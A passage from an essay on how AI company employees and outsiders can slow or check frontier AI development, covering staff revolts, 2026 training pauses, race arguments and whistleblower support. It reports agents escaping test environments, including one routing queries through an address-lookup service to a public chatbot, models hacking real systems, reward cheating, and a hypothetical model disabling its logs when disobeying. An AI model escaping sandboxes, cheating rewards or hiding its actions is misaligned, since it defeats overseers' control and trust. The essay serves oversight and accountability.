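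The victory did not last. Palantir and other contractors took over the work on Maven, so the Pentagon's project continued without Google. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI and saying that democracies should lead. By 2026 staff were writing to Pichai again, this time asking him to refuse classified military work.

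Employees had won a policy that executives could reverse without their consent. A contract or a law would have been harder to undo. The policy still kept Google out of this work for several years. A similar delay in developing AGI could be valuable if researchers used the time to make it safer.

### The staff who defeated OpenAI's board

OpenAI's employees showed far more power in November 2023, but they used it to protect their chief executive, Sam Altman. The company was controlled by a non-profit board, which had to put its mission of benefiting humanity before any duty to investors. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave almost no details.

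By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

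The threat was unusually credible because the signers had little to lose by carrying it out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and, according to the letter, promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Staff also had money at stake, because Altman's removal had put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion. Some people probably signed out of loyalty or under the kind of pressure Leopold Aschenbrenner described.

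Accounts differ on what part safety played in Altman's dismissal, so the outcome was not clearly a defeat for safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety.

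Still, the revolt exposed a weakness in any plan that relies on a board to stop a dangerous project. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". People whose savings and life's work were in the company had little reason to accept that without evidence. A future board that finds a serious danger may need to persuade the staff before it acts, or at least be ready to explain its decision the same day.

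### Larger companies and automated work

Both cases happened before AI did much of the work at AI companies. Twenty resignations would have removed 2.6% of OpenAI's staff when it had 770 employees, but would remove 0.4% of Anthropic's current staff of roughly 5,300. Engineers at a larger company are also less likely to know the chief executive, and critics there need more signatures to be noticed.

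AI agents may reduce employees' power further. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

Suppose 100 researchers and their agents do 410 days of work each day, 100 by people and 310 by agents. If 20 researchers leave and their colleagues take over their agents, the company still gets 390 days of work and loses only 5%. If nobody else can direct those agents, they stop too, and the company loses 20%. Automation therefore weakens the threat to leave only if the remaining staff can supervise more agents. (A day of an agent's work may also be worth much less than a researcher's.)

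The effect could be the opposite for a few people. If a team of five directs work that once needed 50, each of the five is harder to replace in the short run. But the company has to keep only five people content, and fewer people can notice a problem or refuse to take part. Once agents can direct other agents, even those five may lose their leverage.

Investors and competitors limit what employees can win. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may object if it gives up revenue for safety. Its employees also own shares, so a demand that lowers the share price costs their colleagues money. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival with a better model.

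### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic pause training?

In 2026 both companies halted some of their most advanced work, which is what many worried employees wanted.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities |
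| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some hacking tests on unreleased models | Several weeks; some of the training was still on hold in September | Time to add live monitoring and make test environments more secure |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most advanced models | Until it had fixed the fault and tested the repair | An agent had again escaped its test environment |
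| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment; no specific incident |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds. Both companies named this training as one source of their agents' misbehaviour, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating.

Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter. But Roon added that next time the companies should act before they lost control of anything, which implies that the incidents came before the pauses.

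The dates also suggest that the incidents were the cause. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, eight days before the letter appeared. According to Axios, Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that the company had helped shape the letter's wording. If OpenAI helped write its employees' demands, it was probably not yielding to them. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the attack caught OpenAI officials unaware, so if any employee had warned of this danger, the officials either had not heard the warning or had not acted on it.

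The September pause followed another failure. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an agent without internet access could still use a service that looks up website addresses, and found a way to pass questions through it to a public chatbot. OpenAI had tightened its security only a month earlier. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) points out that the company was by then also under pressure from lawmakers and outside experts. The White House did not add to that pressure, since President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

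Employees are hard to separate from the company in these decisions. Micah Carroll, who had signed the July letter, leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, and he announced that the company had stopped running its most capable models. Jakub Pachocki, another signer, directs its research. Constantin describes an essay in which Pachocki calls for voluntary slowdowns, and he has the authority to bring one about. Senior staff who already wanted caution may have responded to an incident with a pause when others would have made a quick repair.

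Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of internal influence, because no incident forced it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to alignment and other projects. Staff had been warning in public for months by then, but so had Amodei, and a chief executive who has asked the whole industry to slow down looks foolish if his own company does nothing. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, shows that he announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing. The company had already raised $81 billion, so the announcement carried less financial risk than it would have a month earlier.

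A shortage of computing power may have influenced OpenAI. When Altman told staff in September that the company might slow down, heavy use of Astra had just forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of computing power gives up less by training more slowly. That shortage cannot explain the July pause, which began before Astra's release.

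The pauses were also limited. Smaller training runs continued during the first pause, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Ten days after announcing that pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the time it disclosed its summer pause.

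The most lasting change may be technical. OpenAI built a monitoring system that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Under this rule, a manager who wants to continue has to show that the model is safe, whereas otherwise an employee who wants to stop it would have to persuade a manager. Employees who design these rules may achieve more than those who argue about each incident. But a company can weaken an internal rule, as Google did with its principles. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

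### The race argument

Many people who fear AGI work at companies that are trying to build it, like the Anthropic colleagues whom Jacob Coxon described. Their reasoning has roughly this form:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. We are more careful than the others who might build it.
3. The world is safer if the most careful company leads.
4. So we should try to lead.

The first premise is probably true if "we" means a single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. The premise is much less certain if "we" means all the leading companies, because each one's determination to continue helps make AGI seem inevitable to the others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technology follows money and regulation changes what is profitable. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and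 that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He may be right that China would not stop. But the premise also leaves out timing. Even if someone will build AGI eventually, it matters whether that happens in two years or ten.

Employees at several companies believe the second premise about their own employer, and at most one group can be right. Anthropic has the best claim, since Coxon called it by far the most responsible even as he resigned. But a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough, and Claude also broke into real systems. Companies can also become less careful under pressure. Critics of the AI companies point out that OpenAI began as a non-profit and later took billions from Microsoft, and that Google merged DeepMind with a more commercial research group.

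Assessing the third premise takes some arithmetic, because joining a race can speed it up. Suppose a careless company is going to build the first AGI, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. A careful company then joins the race, with a 40% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk falls to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15% = 13%. But the competition makes both companies hurry. If that adds three percentage points whoever wins, the total rises to 16%, one point higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

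Now suppose the careless company copies some of its rival's safety practices, which lowers its risk by two percentage points. The total becomes 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 16% = 14.8%, slightly lower than if the careful company had stayed out. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument can depend less on who wins than on whether companies copy each other's precautions.

Amodei defends Anthropic on these grounds. By a "Race to the Top" he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field. The two companies' similar monitoring systems and pauses fit his theory. But OpenAI disclosed its pause first, which suggests that a company can set a good example without being the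 most careful one. Companies alarmed by the same thing can also copy each other without competing for staff or customers.

A lead helps only if the company is willing to give some of it up. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example, and Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points. He also writes that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint has force because, as Evan Hubinger admitted, Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Employees who accept the race argument could reasonably ask their leaders to write down in advance what evidence would make them stop. Otherwise, leaders can use the argument to justify continuing after almost any discovery, because some rival will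 nearly always seem worse.

Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The argument may still be right, but the people judging whether Anthropic should lead are those who gain most if it does. That is a good reason to want outsiders to check the second premise.

### Does staying lend a company legitimacy?

Some critics think a safety researcher does harm just by working at a frontier AI company. Her presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and persuade politicians that strict laws are unnecessary. Her research can also make its products more useful, because customers want a model that does what they ask. She may also stop noticing things that would once have alarmed her, because she spends her days among well-paid colleagues who share the company's aims.

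Employees who stay argue that if they left, the company would replace them with someone less skilled or less concerned about safety. They add that coworkers' beliefs tend to converge, so a persuasive employee can change what her colleagues consider normal. Anthropic offers some support for this because its staff openly debate the risk of human extinction, though its founders took that risk seriously from the start.

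The disagreement is partly about whether to consider the effect of one person refusing or of many. If one researcher refuses a job, the company hires the next applicant and little changes. If every researcher who worries about AGI refused, the company would struggle to fill its safety team and could no longer cite respected researchers on its staff. It might also carry on with nobody left inside who would object. The critics' boycott therefore needs coordination, as open letters do, and its benefits depend on politicians or the public noticing it and acting on it.

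An employee who publicly criticises her company while working there can reduce the harm the critics object to. Hubinger and Samuel Marks lend Anthropic some credibility, but they have also said publicly that it cannot yet align the systems it hopes to build. A researcher who stays and says nothing lends the company credibility without that correction. She may have influence that outsiders cannot see, and a private record of the decisions she changed would help her judge whether she does. If the record is still empty after two years, that is some evidence that she does not.

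### A worried engineer or a safety specialist?

Companies employ safety specialists to look for dangers, so a manager may treat another warning from them as routine. If a capabilities engineer, whose job is to make models more powerful, says the work should stop, colleagues may be more surprised and take her more seriously.

An objection from a capabilities engineer can be stronger evidence of danger than one from a safety specialist, as the likelihood ratio used earlier for executives shows. Suppose 80% of safety specialists would object to a dangerous project and 60% would object to a harmless one. A specialist's objection then multiplies the odds of danger by 80/60, or about 1.3. If 20% of capabilities engineers would object to the dangerous project and 5% to the harmless one, an engineer's objection multiplies the odds by four. With these invented figures, an engineer's silence is still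 weak evidence of safety, because four in five would say nothing about a real danger.

An engineer may also be able to delay a training run by refusing to work on it. But if a safety specialist stops work, the company may release the model on schedule with fewer checks, unless its rules require her approval. Engineers may also know about new capabilities before the safety team does.

But she may know less about what they imply. Field's survey suggests that many people who build AI have not studied how it might escape control, so a manager could fairly ask whether a worried engineer had. Coxon's work on capabilities made his warning unusual, but support from Hubinger, an alignment specialist, was probably what made it hard to dismiss. Inside a company, an objection is probably strongest when an engineer describes what the model did and a specialist explains why it matters.

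## How can outsiders persuade insiders and support those who speak?

Insiders need different kinds of help. An engineer who sees a model misbehave may have a safety specialist at her company who can tell her what it means, but if she fears she could lose her job for asking, she needs someone outside. Some insiders think people exaggerate the danger of AGI, some are worried but have told nobody, and a few have decided to speak and want to do it safely. Many executives have already said in public that they are worried, and outsiders want them to act on it.

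An outsider should first work out which of these four audiences she is addressing, because a reading list won't help a researcher who is already very worried about AGI, and a lawyer can do little for someone who thinks AGI is science fiction.

| Audience | What they lack | What outsiders can offer | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced | A reason to take the danger seriously | Long conversations and technical examples | Follow-up interviews, without a comparison group |
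| Worried but silent | Confidence in their own judgment, and allies | Anonymous expert advice; ways to find colleagues who agree | Surveys of what staff need, but not of results |
| Ready to speak | A safe route, and money | Lawyers, grants and secure channels | Individual cases |
| Executives | A reason to act before their rivals do | Specific requests, backed by staff, investors or law | Some improvement after a new law; campaigns are hard to judge |

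### What changes a researcher's mind?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked about the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or testers to catch any problem before release. Many assumed other people were already dealing with it.

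Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are impressive for a single conversation, but they rely on the researchers' own accounts, and Gates had no comparison group. In Field's later experiment, which had one, a few minutes' reading did not clearly raise concern. The difference may be explained by a conversation's ability, unlike an article's, to address a person's own objection. Nine of the 30 people who told Gates at some point that AGI would never arrive also gave a date for it in the same interview, so some may have changed their minds as they talked.

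The objection that tests will reveal every danger before it does any harm has since become harder to defend, because in 2026 several companies' models broke into real computer systems during testing.

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) compared 28 researchers' ratings of eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers, picked at random from people who had published at three leading conferences, rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken part in the 2013 conversation with MIRI, wrote their favourite, a series of posts on how AI changes as it grows. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. The researchers disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted evidence and to hear from other AI researchers.

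The study is small, so small gaps between texts' scores may mean little. Chance could easily explain why Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 for liking and the runner-up 5.4. Everyone went through the texts in the same order and could see the authors' names, so order and reputation may have influenced the ratings.

More seriously, the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Commenters on Gates and Burns pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that a catastrophe could happen. One guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Researchers may have preferred the posts because agreeing with them required less, so an organiser who picks texts by popularity could end up with ones that don't explain the risk.

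For *Big Picture AI Safety*, the research organisation FAR AI asked 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes their own movement had made. Nine mentioned too much reliance on abstract argument, eight insularity and six poor communication. They disagreed about how to communicate better. Four thought some voices were too extreme or weird, whereas David Krueger thought people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. The counts are minimums because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

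Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older, theoretical work in these interviews, saying that there were no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time. Such models exist now, so someone trying to persuade an engineer can start with a record of what a model did. This is probably the best advice from the studies, though it rests on what researchers say they like, not on proof that it persuades them.

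### Would a convinced industry be enough?

In 2012 the Singularity Institute planned to talk to leading researchers. Ten years later, a long post on an online forum proposed a much more ambitious version of that plan. It argued that people who feared AGI had concentrated on the technical problem and neglected the industry, and that a solution to alignment would be little use if companies refused to adopt it because it made training 10% more expensive. The author also thought safety research could grow quickly. If 49 researchers worked on other things for every one who worked on safety, an extra 2% of everyone's time would double the work on safety.

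The author preferred approaching a few leading researchers to appealing to the whole field. Organisers could also tell people openly that safety work was interesting and might pay well, and make it easier to switch to it. Companies might adopt some safety research without persuasion because they would find it useful, and the main candidate was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The author was warier of campaigns aimed at politicians and the public, which might lead to badly drafted rules and turn researchers against the people who had asked for them.

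The proposal called getting the industry to take AI risk seriously "a necessary and sufficient condition for survival". One commenter replied that it would only give researchers more time. They would still have to solve alignment, and computing would keep getting cheaper until someone could build a dangerous AI in a basement. The author answered that a worried industry would do the technical work itself, so the small community then working on alignment would no longer have to.

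Events since then support the commenter's view. Worried leaders have delayed some training by a few weeks, but according to Hubinger, Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Another commenter thought persuasion would achieve little without suitable work to offer. Doctoral students need results they can publish within about a year, and safety research then had few such projects. Gates's interviews fit this view, since only 13 of the 55 people who discussed whether they might work on alignment were potentially interested, and almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific question or better incentives.

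A second plan from that period was to recruit researchers from capabilities work, one conversation at a time, until most of the field worked on safety. A critic estimated that this would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours, since more than 10,000 people had attended a single conference in 2019. A supporter replied that fewer than 1,000 people were driving progress towards general AI.

The critic also doubted that recruitment would slow AI down much, and assumed that each doubling of research effort produces about the same amount of progress. Suppose 980 researchers work on capabilities and 20 on safety, and ten move from capabilities to safety. Safety research grows from 20 people to 30, which is 0.58 of a doubling (log₂ 1.5), while capabilities research shrinks from 980 to 970, or 0.015 of a doubling. By this measure, the move does about 40 times as much to advance safety as to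 slow capabilities. Organisers might therefore do as much good, with much less effort, by recruiting students who are already interested.

### Is it worth convincing ordinary employees?

Two people who worked on AI safety debated this when OpenAI had, by one guess, about 100 employees. The sceptic compared outreach to selling software to hospitals. A sensible company finds out who makes each hospital's buying decisions instead of advertising to every doctor. Similarly, the sceptic argued, an outsider who wants an AI company to stop publishing its advances should find the people who decide what to publish and explain the reasoning to them. The sceptic thought making random employees more worried might do some good, but much less for the same effort.

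The supporter imagined an ordinary employee running tests on a model during training. The employee sees the model's abilities rising dangerously fast, stops the run and takes a graph of the rise to the company's leaders, who agree with a rival to stop scaling. In the supporter's view, outsiders could not know who that employee would be or which decision would matter, so they should help everyone at the company think clearly about the danger. The company was also small enough that good ideas would reach the top quickly.

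The sceptic replied that organisations of more than about 100 people rarely become more sensible, because they reward achievements that managers can easily see. If a company requires models to pass a safety test before release, staff gain by building models that pass it, even if everyone is vaguely worried about AGI.

The companies' growth has strengthened the sceptic's case, since nobody can have a long conversation with each of several thousand employees. But Jacob Coxon was not a senior decision-maker, and his resignation drew public statements from people much closer to the decisions. Ordinary employees can matter by speaking in public, even if they have little influence on what the company does next.

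Persuasion can also backfire. The sceptic cited Elon Musk, who became convinced that AI was dangerous and then helped found OpenAI, which many people believe sped up the race. Five of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had played some part in the founding of all three. Arguments that AGI is dangerous also imply that it is powerful, so an ambitious listener may decide to build it first. Outsiders can lower this risk by asking for a specific action, such as delaying a release, instead of only trying to make people worry.

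### Expert advice without a disclosure

Employees who worry about something at work often cannot tell whether their concern is justified. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Berlin, surveyed staff at frontier AI companies. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, the host reports that about half were not confident they could judge whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern. More than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it. Staff chose whether to take part, so people who already had concerns may be over-represented.

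The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had faced the problem himself as one of the people OpenAI asked to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. He thought the project was too small and the safety measures were ineffective. He had no support organisation to turn to, so he consulted friends who worked on AI safety, then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. He says the company dismissed him from the project for doing so.

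AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a service that lets insiders test a concern before they disclose anything:

1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify her or her company. She sends it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from.
2. AIWI's staff help her to sharpen the question, by anonymous call if necessary, and choose independent experts with her.
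3. Experts who have agreed to keep the exchange confidential send their answers, and AIWI passes follow-up questions back and forth.
4. She can then stop, or ask AIWI to introduce her to a lawyer. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI illustrates this with Tom, who works at a fictional company that does not publish its safety tests. He first asks whether the company should publish them. AIWI helps him reword the question to ask what a company should consider when deciding whether to publish, and what other companies have done. Experts answer in about three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to argue for a change in policy.

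The service's main safeguard, that the expert cannot know what a model did, is also its main weakness. The expert can explain in general what would make a failed test alarming, but cannot say whether a particular failure is. AIWI does not promise to find an expert, get a correct answer or keep the person asking perfectly anonymous. The need for such advice is well supported, but no published study seems to show whether people who receive it make better decisions.

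### Finding out whether colleagues agree

A worried employee may also want to know whether anyone else has noticed the same thing. Psst.org, a non-profit that supports technology workers, offers a digital safe for this. According to Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows*, the safe checks that a report comes from a real insider, then encrypts it so that nobody can read it. It unlocks the report only when enough other reports arrive from the same company about the same subject. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, presents this as a way to spare insiders from having to go first.

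The safe works better when more people have seen the problem. Suppose ten employees have seen it, and each independently has a 10% chance of depositing a report. If one deposits a report and the safe requires two, the chance that at least one of the other nine also deposits one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If the safe requires three, at least two of the other nine must deposit reports, and the chance of that is 23%. If only two people have seen the problem and the safe requires two reports, the chance that the second person also deposits one is 10%.

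A higher threshold means more people come forward together, but it also makes a true report more likely to stay locked. The safe therefore suits problems that many people can see, such as managers ignoring safety test results, but works poorly for urgent dangers, especially those that only one engineer has found.

### Lawyers, money and secure channels

Even raising a concern with a manager can lead to punishment, so an employee should ideally see a lawyer before she does anything. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* warns that most insiders seek support far too late. Lawyer-client privilege generally keeps what she tells her lawyer confidential, so she can discuss details she could not put in an anonymous question. Few whistleblower lawyers know much about AI, but AIWI's *Contact Hub* explains that they can ask AIWI to bring in technical experts.

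AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations that give free legal advice and can help with costs. LASST pays legal expenses in American cases about AI safety. Psst.org and The Signals Network work worldwide and can also help pay for counselling, security and living costs during a case. All three accept an anonymous first conversation and decide case by case whom to support. AIWI suggests approaching one at a time, so that fewer people know about the case, and having a lawyer make contact if the employee already has one.

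According to AIWI, legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, and whistleblowers afterwards earn an average of 7% to 10% less a year. At the top of both ranges, an engineer earning $300,000 would lose $350,000 over five years ($200,000 in fees and $30,000 a year in pay). A grant could cover much of the legal bill, but the listed expenses do not include lost shares, which are often the biggest financial reason to stay quiet.

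A lawyer can also arrange contact with a regulator. The EU launched a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Many newsrooms use SecureDrop, which lets a source send documents anonymously. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists asked a colleague who had never used SecureDrop to try it, and planned several changes as a result, according to *A first-timer's guide to anonymously leaking information via SecureDrop*. Such tools hide where a message came from, but a source can still be identified if she reveals something that only she knew.

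AIWI's *Publications* lists a collection of 22 whistleblowing cases at AI and other technology companies, 16 of them anonymous. AIWI reports that one person's warnings to American regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. The collection shows that speaking out can work, but not how often it does or whether legal and financial help was decisive.

### One engineer, from doubt to decision

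Consider again the California engineer who noticed that a new model sometimes switches off its logs. The rest of her story is invented too.

Her manager calls the fault minor, and she is not sure he is wrong. She writes a dated note of what she saw and whom she told, and leaves it on her work computer. She copies no files, because taking them could give the company grounds to dismiss her, and the legal funds do not support disclosures of illegally obtained information.

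That weekend she uses her own laptop to ask Third Opinion when it is reasonable to use an AI if some records of its actions are missing. Three weeks later two experts tell her it depends on when the records go missing. An ordinary bug should lose records about as often when the model follows its instructions as when it breaks them. She checks using a separate security record that she can access through her job. The logs are missing from 1% of the runs in which the model followed its instructions and 20% of the runs in which it broke them. With several hundred runs of each kind, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

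The company plans to start using the model in two weeks, so she asks the experts nothing further and calls one of the legal organisations. The lawyer asks what her job is, when her shares vest and whether she needs the job for a visa. He also reads the company's published safety framework. It requires complete logs, so she can report a broken commitment without having to rely on protections meant for safety staff.

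The lawyer can explain the choice, but she has to decide whether to wait five weeks for her next $250,000 of shares to vest. By then, the model will have been running for three weeks.

She decides to report the fault now, in writing, to the officer responsible for the framework. She includes the two percentages and leaves out her opinion of her manager. She and the lawyer agree that she will go to the state's attorney general if the company starts using the model without fixing the fault. People usually start by reporting inside the company. Koch, AIWI's founder, says in The Cognitive Revolution that more than 70% of people who reported to the SEC had first raised the matter internally.

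If the company fixes the fault, she may never need to speak to anyone outside it. The advice would have been just as useful if the two percentages had been the same, because she could have dropped the matter after three weeks without accusing anyone.

### What to ask of executives

Outsiders can ask executives who already call for a slowdown to do something specific, and then check whether they do it, rather than give them another argument that AGI is dangerous. AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign, which more than 30 organisations had joined by 2025, asks companies to publish their rules for handling employees' concerns and, at a second level, results such as how many reports they received, how long they took to respond and how many people complained of retaliation. Koch suggests also watching the share of anonymous reports, which should fall as staff come to trust the system.

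Companies have responded to the campaign in different ways. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy without being prompted by a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. Anthropic supported SB 53, so it might have published the policy without the campaign. Another company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a letter demanding that it stop.

The evidence for changing the law is somewhat better. Koch cites a Transparency International study of more than 70 companies, which he thinks were in the Netherlands. Their internal reporting systems improved markedly between 2019 and 2024, as the EU's whistleblower directive took effect. Koch's explanation is that companies improve their own channels when staff can easily go to a regulator instead. The study compared companies before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. Investors can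 also apply pressure. In 2022 Trillium Asset Management called on Google to improve its whistleblowing system, and Anthropic's new shareholders could ask Anthropic to do the same.

Some campaigners would rather build a mass movement than persuade executives in private. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a movement would drop the risk of extinction in favour of more popular causes and damage the experts' credibility. Both could be right, because executives have to care about customers and voters, whereas an unconvinced engineer will probably listen more to someone who knows the technology.

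### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Commenters on Gates and Burns disagreed about whether it was honest to choose arguments for their appeal. One suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting researchers work out the implications for themselves. Another found this frightening because the technique would work equally well for a false claim. The first replied that he had never proposed saying anything untrue and would be happy for people who doubted the danger to use the same method on him.

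One useful test from that reply is whether the persuader would accept the same treatment from an opponent. Under a second test, from the 2022 proposal to change the industry, an organiser should drop any plan that would fail if everyone knew all of it and the thinking behind it. An honest conversation about AGI passes both tests, as does a dinner for engineers where the hosts say why they are holding it. Befriending an engineer while hiding the purpose fails the second test and probably the first.

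Pressure on companies can become harassment. In March 2026 between a few dozen and about two hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office against the AI race. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. The man police arrested had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Protesting at a company's office is legitimate, but frightening its staff at home is wrong, however dangerous AGI may be.

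An employee can lose her job over contact with outsiders even when nobody means any harm. Soon after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, it dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) reports that the three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

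Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Either way, an outside researcher who asks a friend at an AI company for a few details risks the friend's job, not her own, and whistleblower laws may not protect the friend.

Organisers should take seriously that employees who speak out risk more than the people asking them to. Suppose a campaign asks 50 employees to make a public statement, and each has a 2% chance of losing her job and $3 million in shares. On average, one of them will lose both, while the organiser loses nothing. The statement may still be worth making, but the employees can decide that only if the organiser tells them the odds as honestly as she can. She should also find out whether an anonymous signature or a confidential report would achieve as much, and pay for each employee to see an independent lawyer,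 whose duty is to the employee and who is free to advise her to say nothing.
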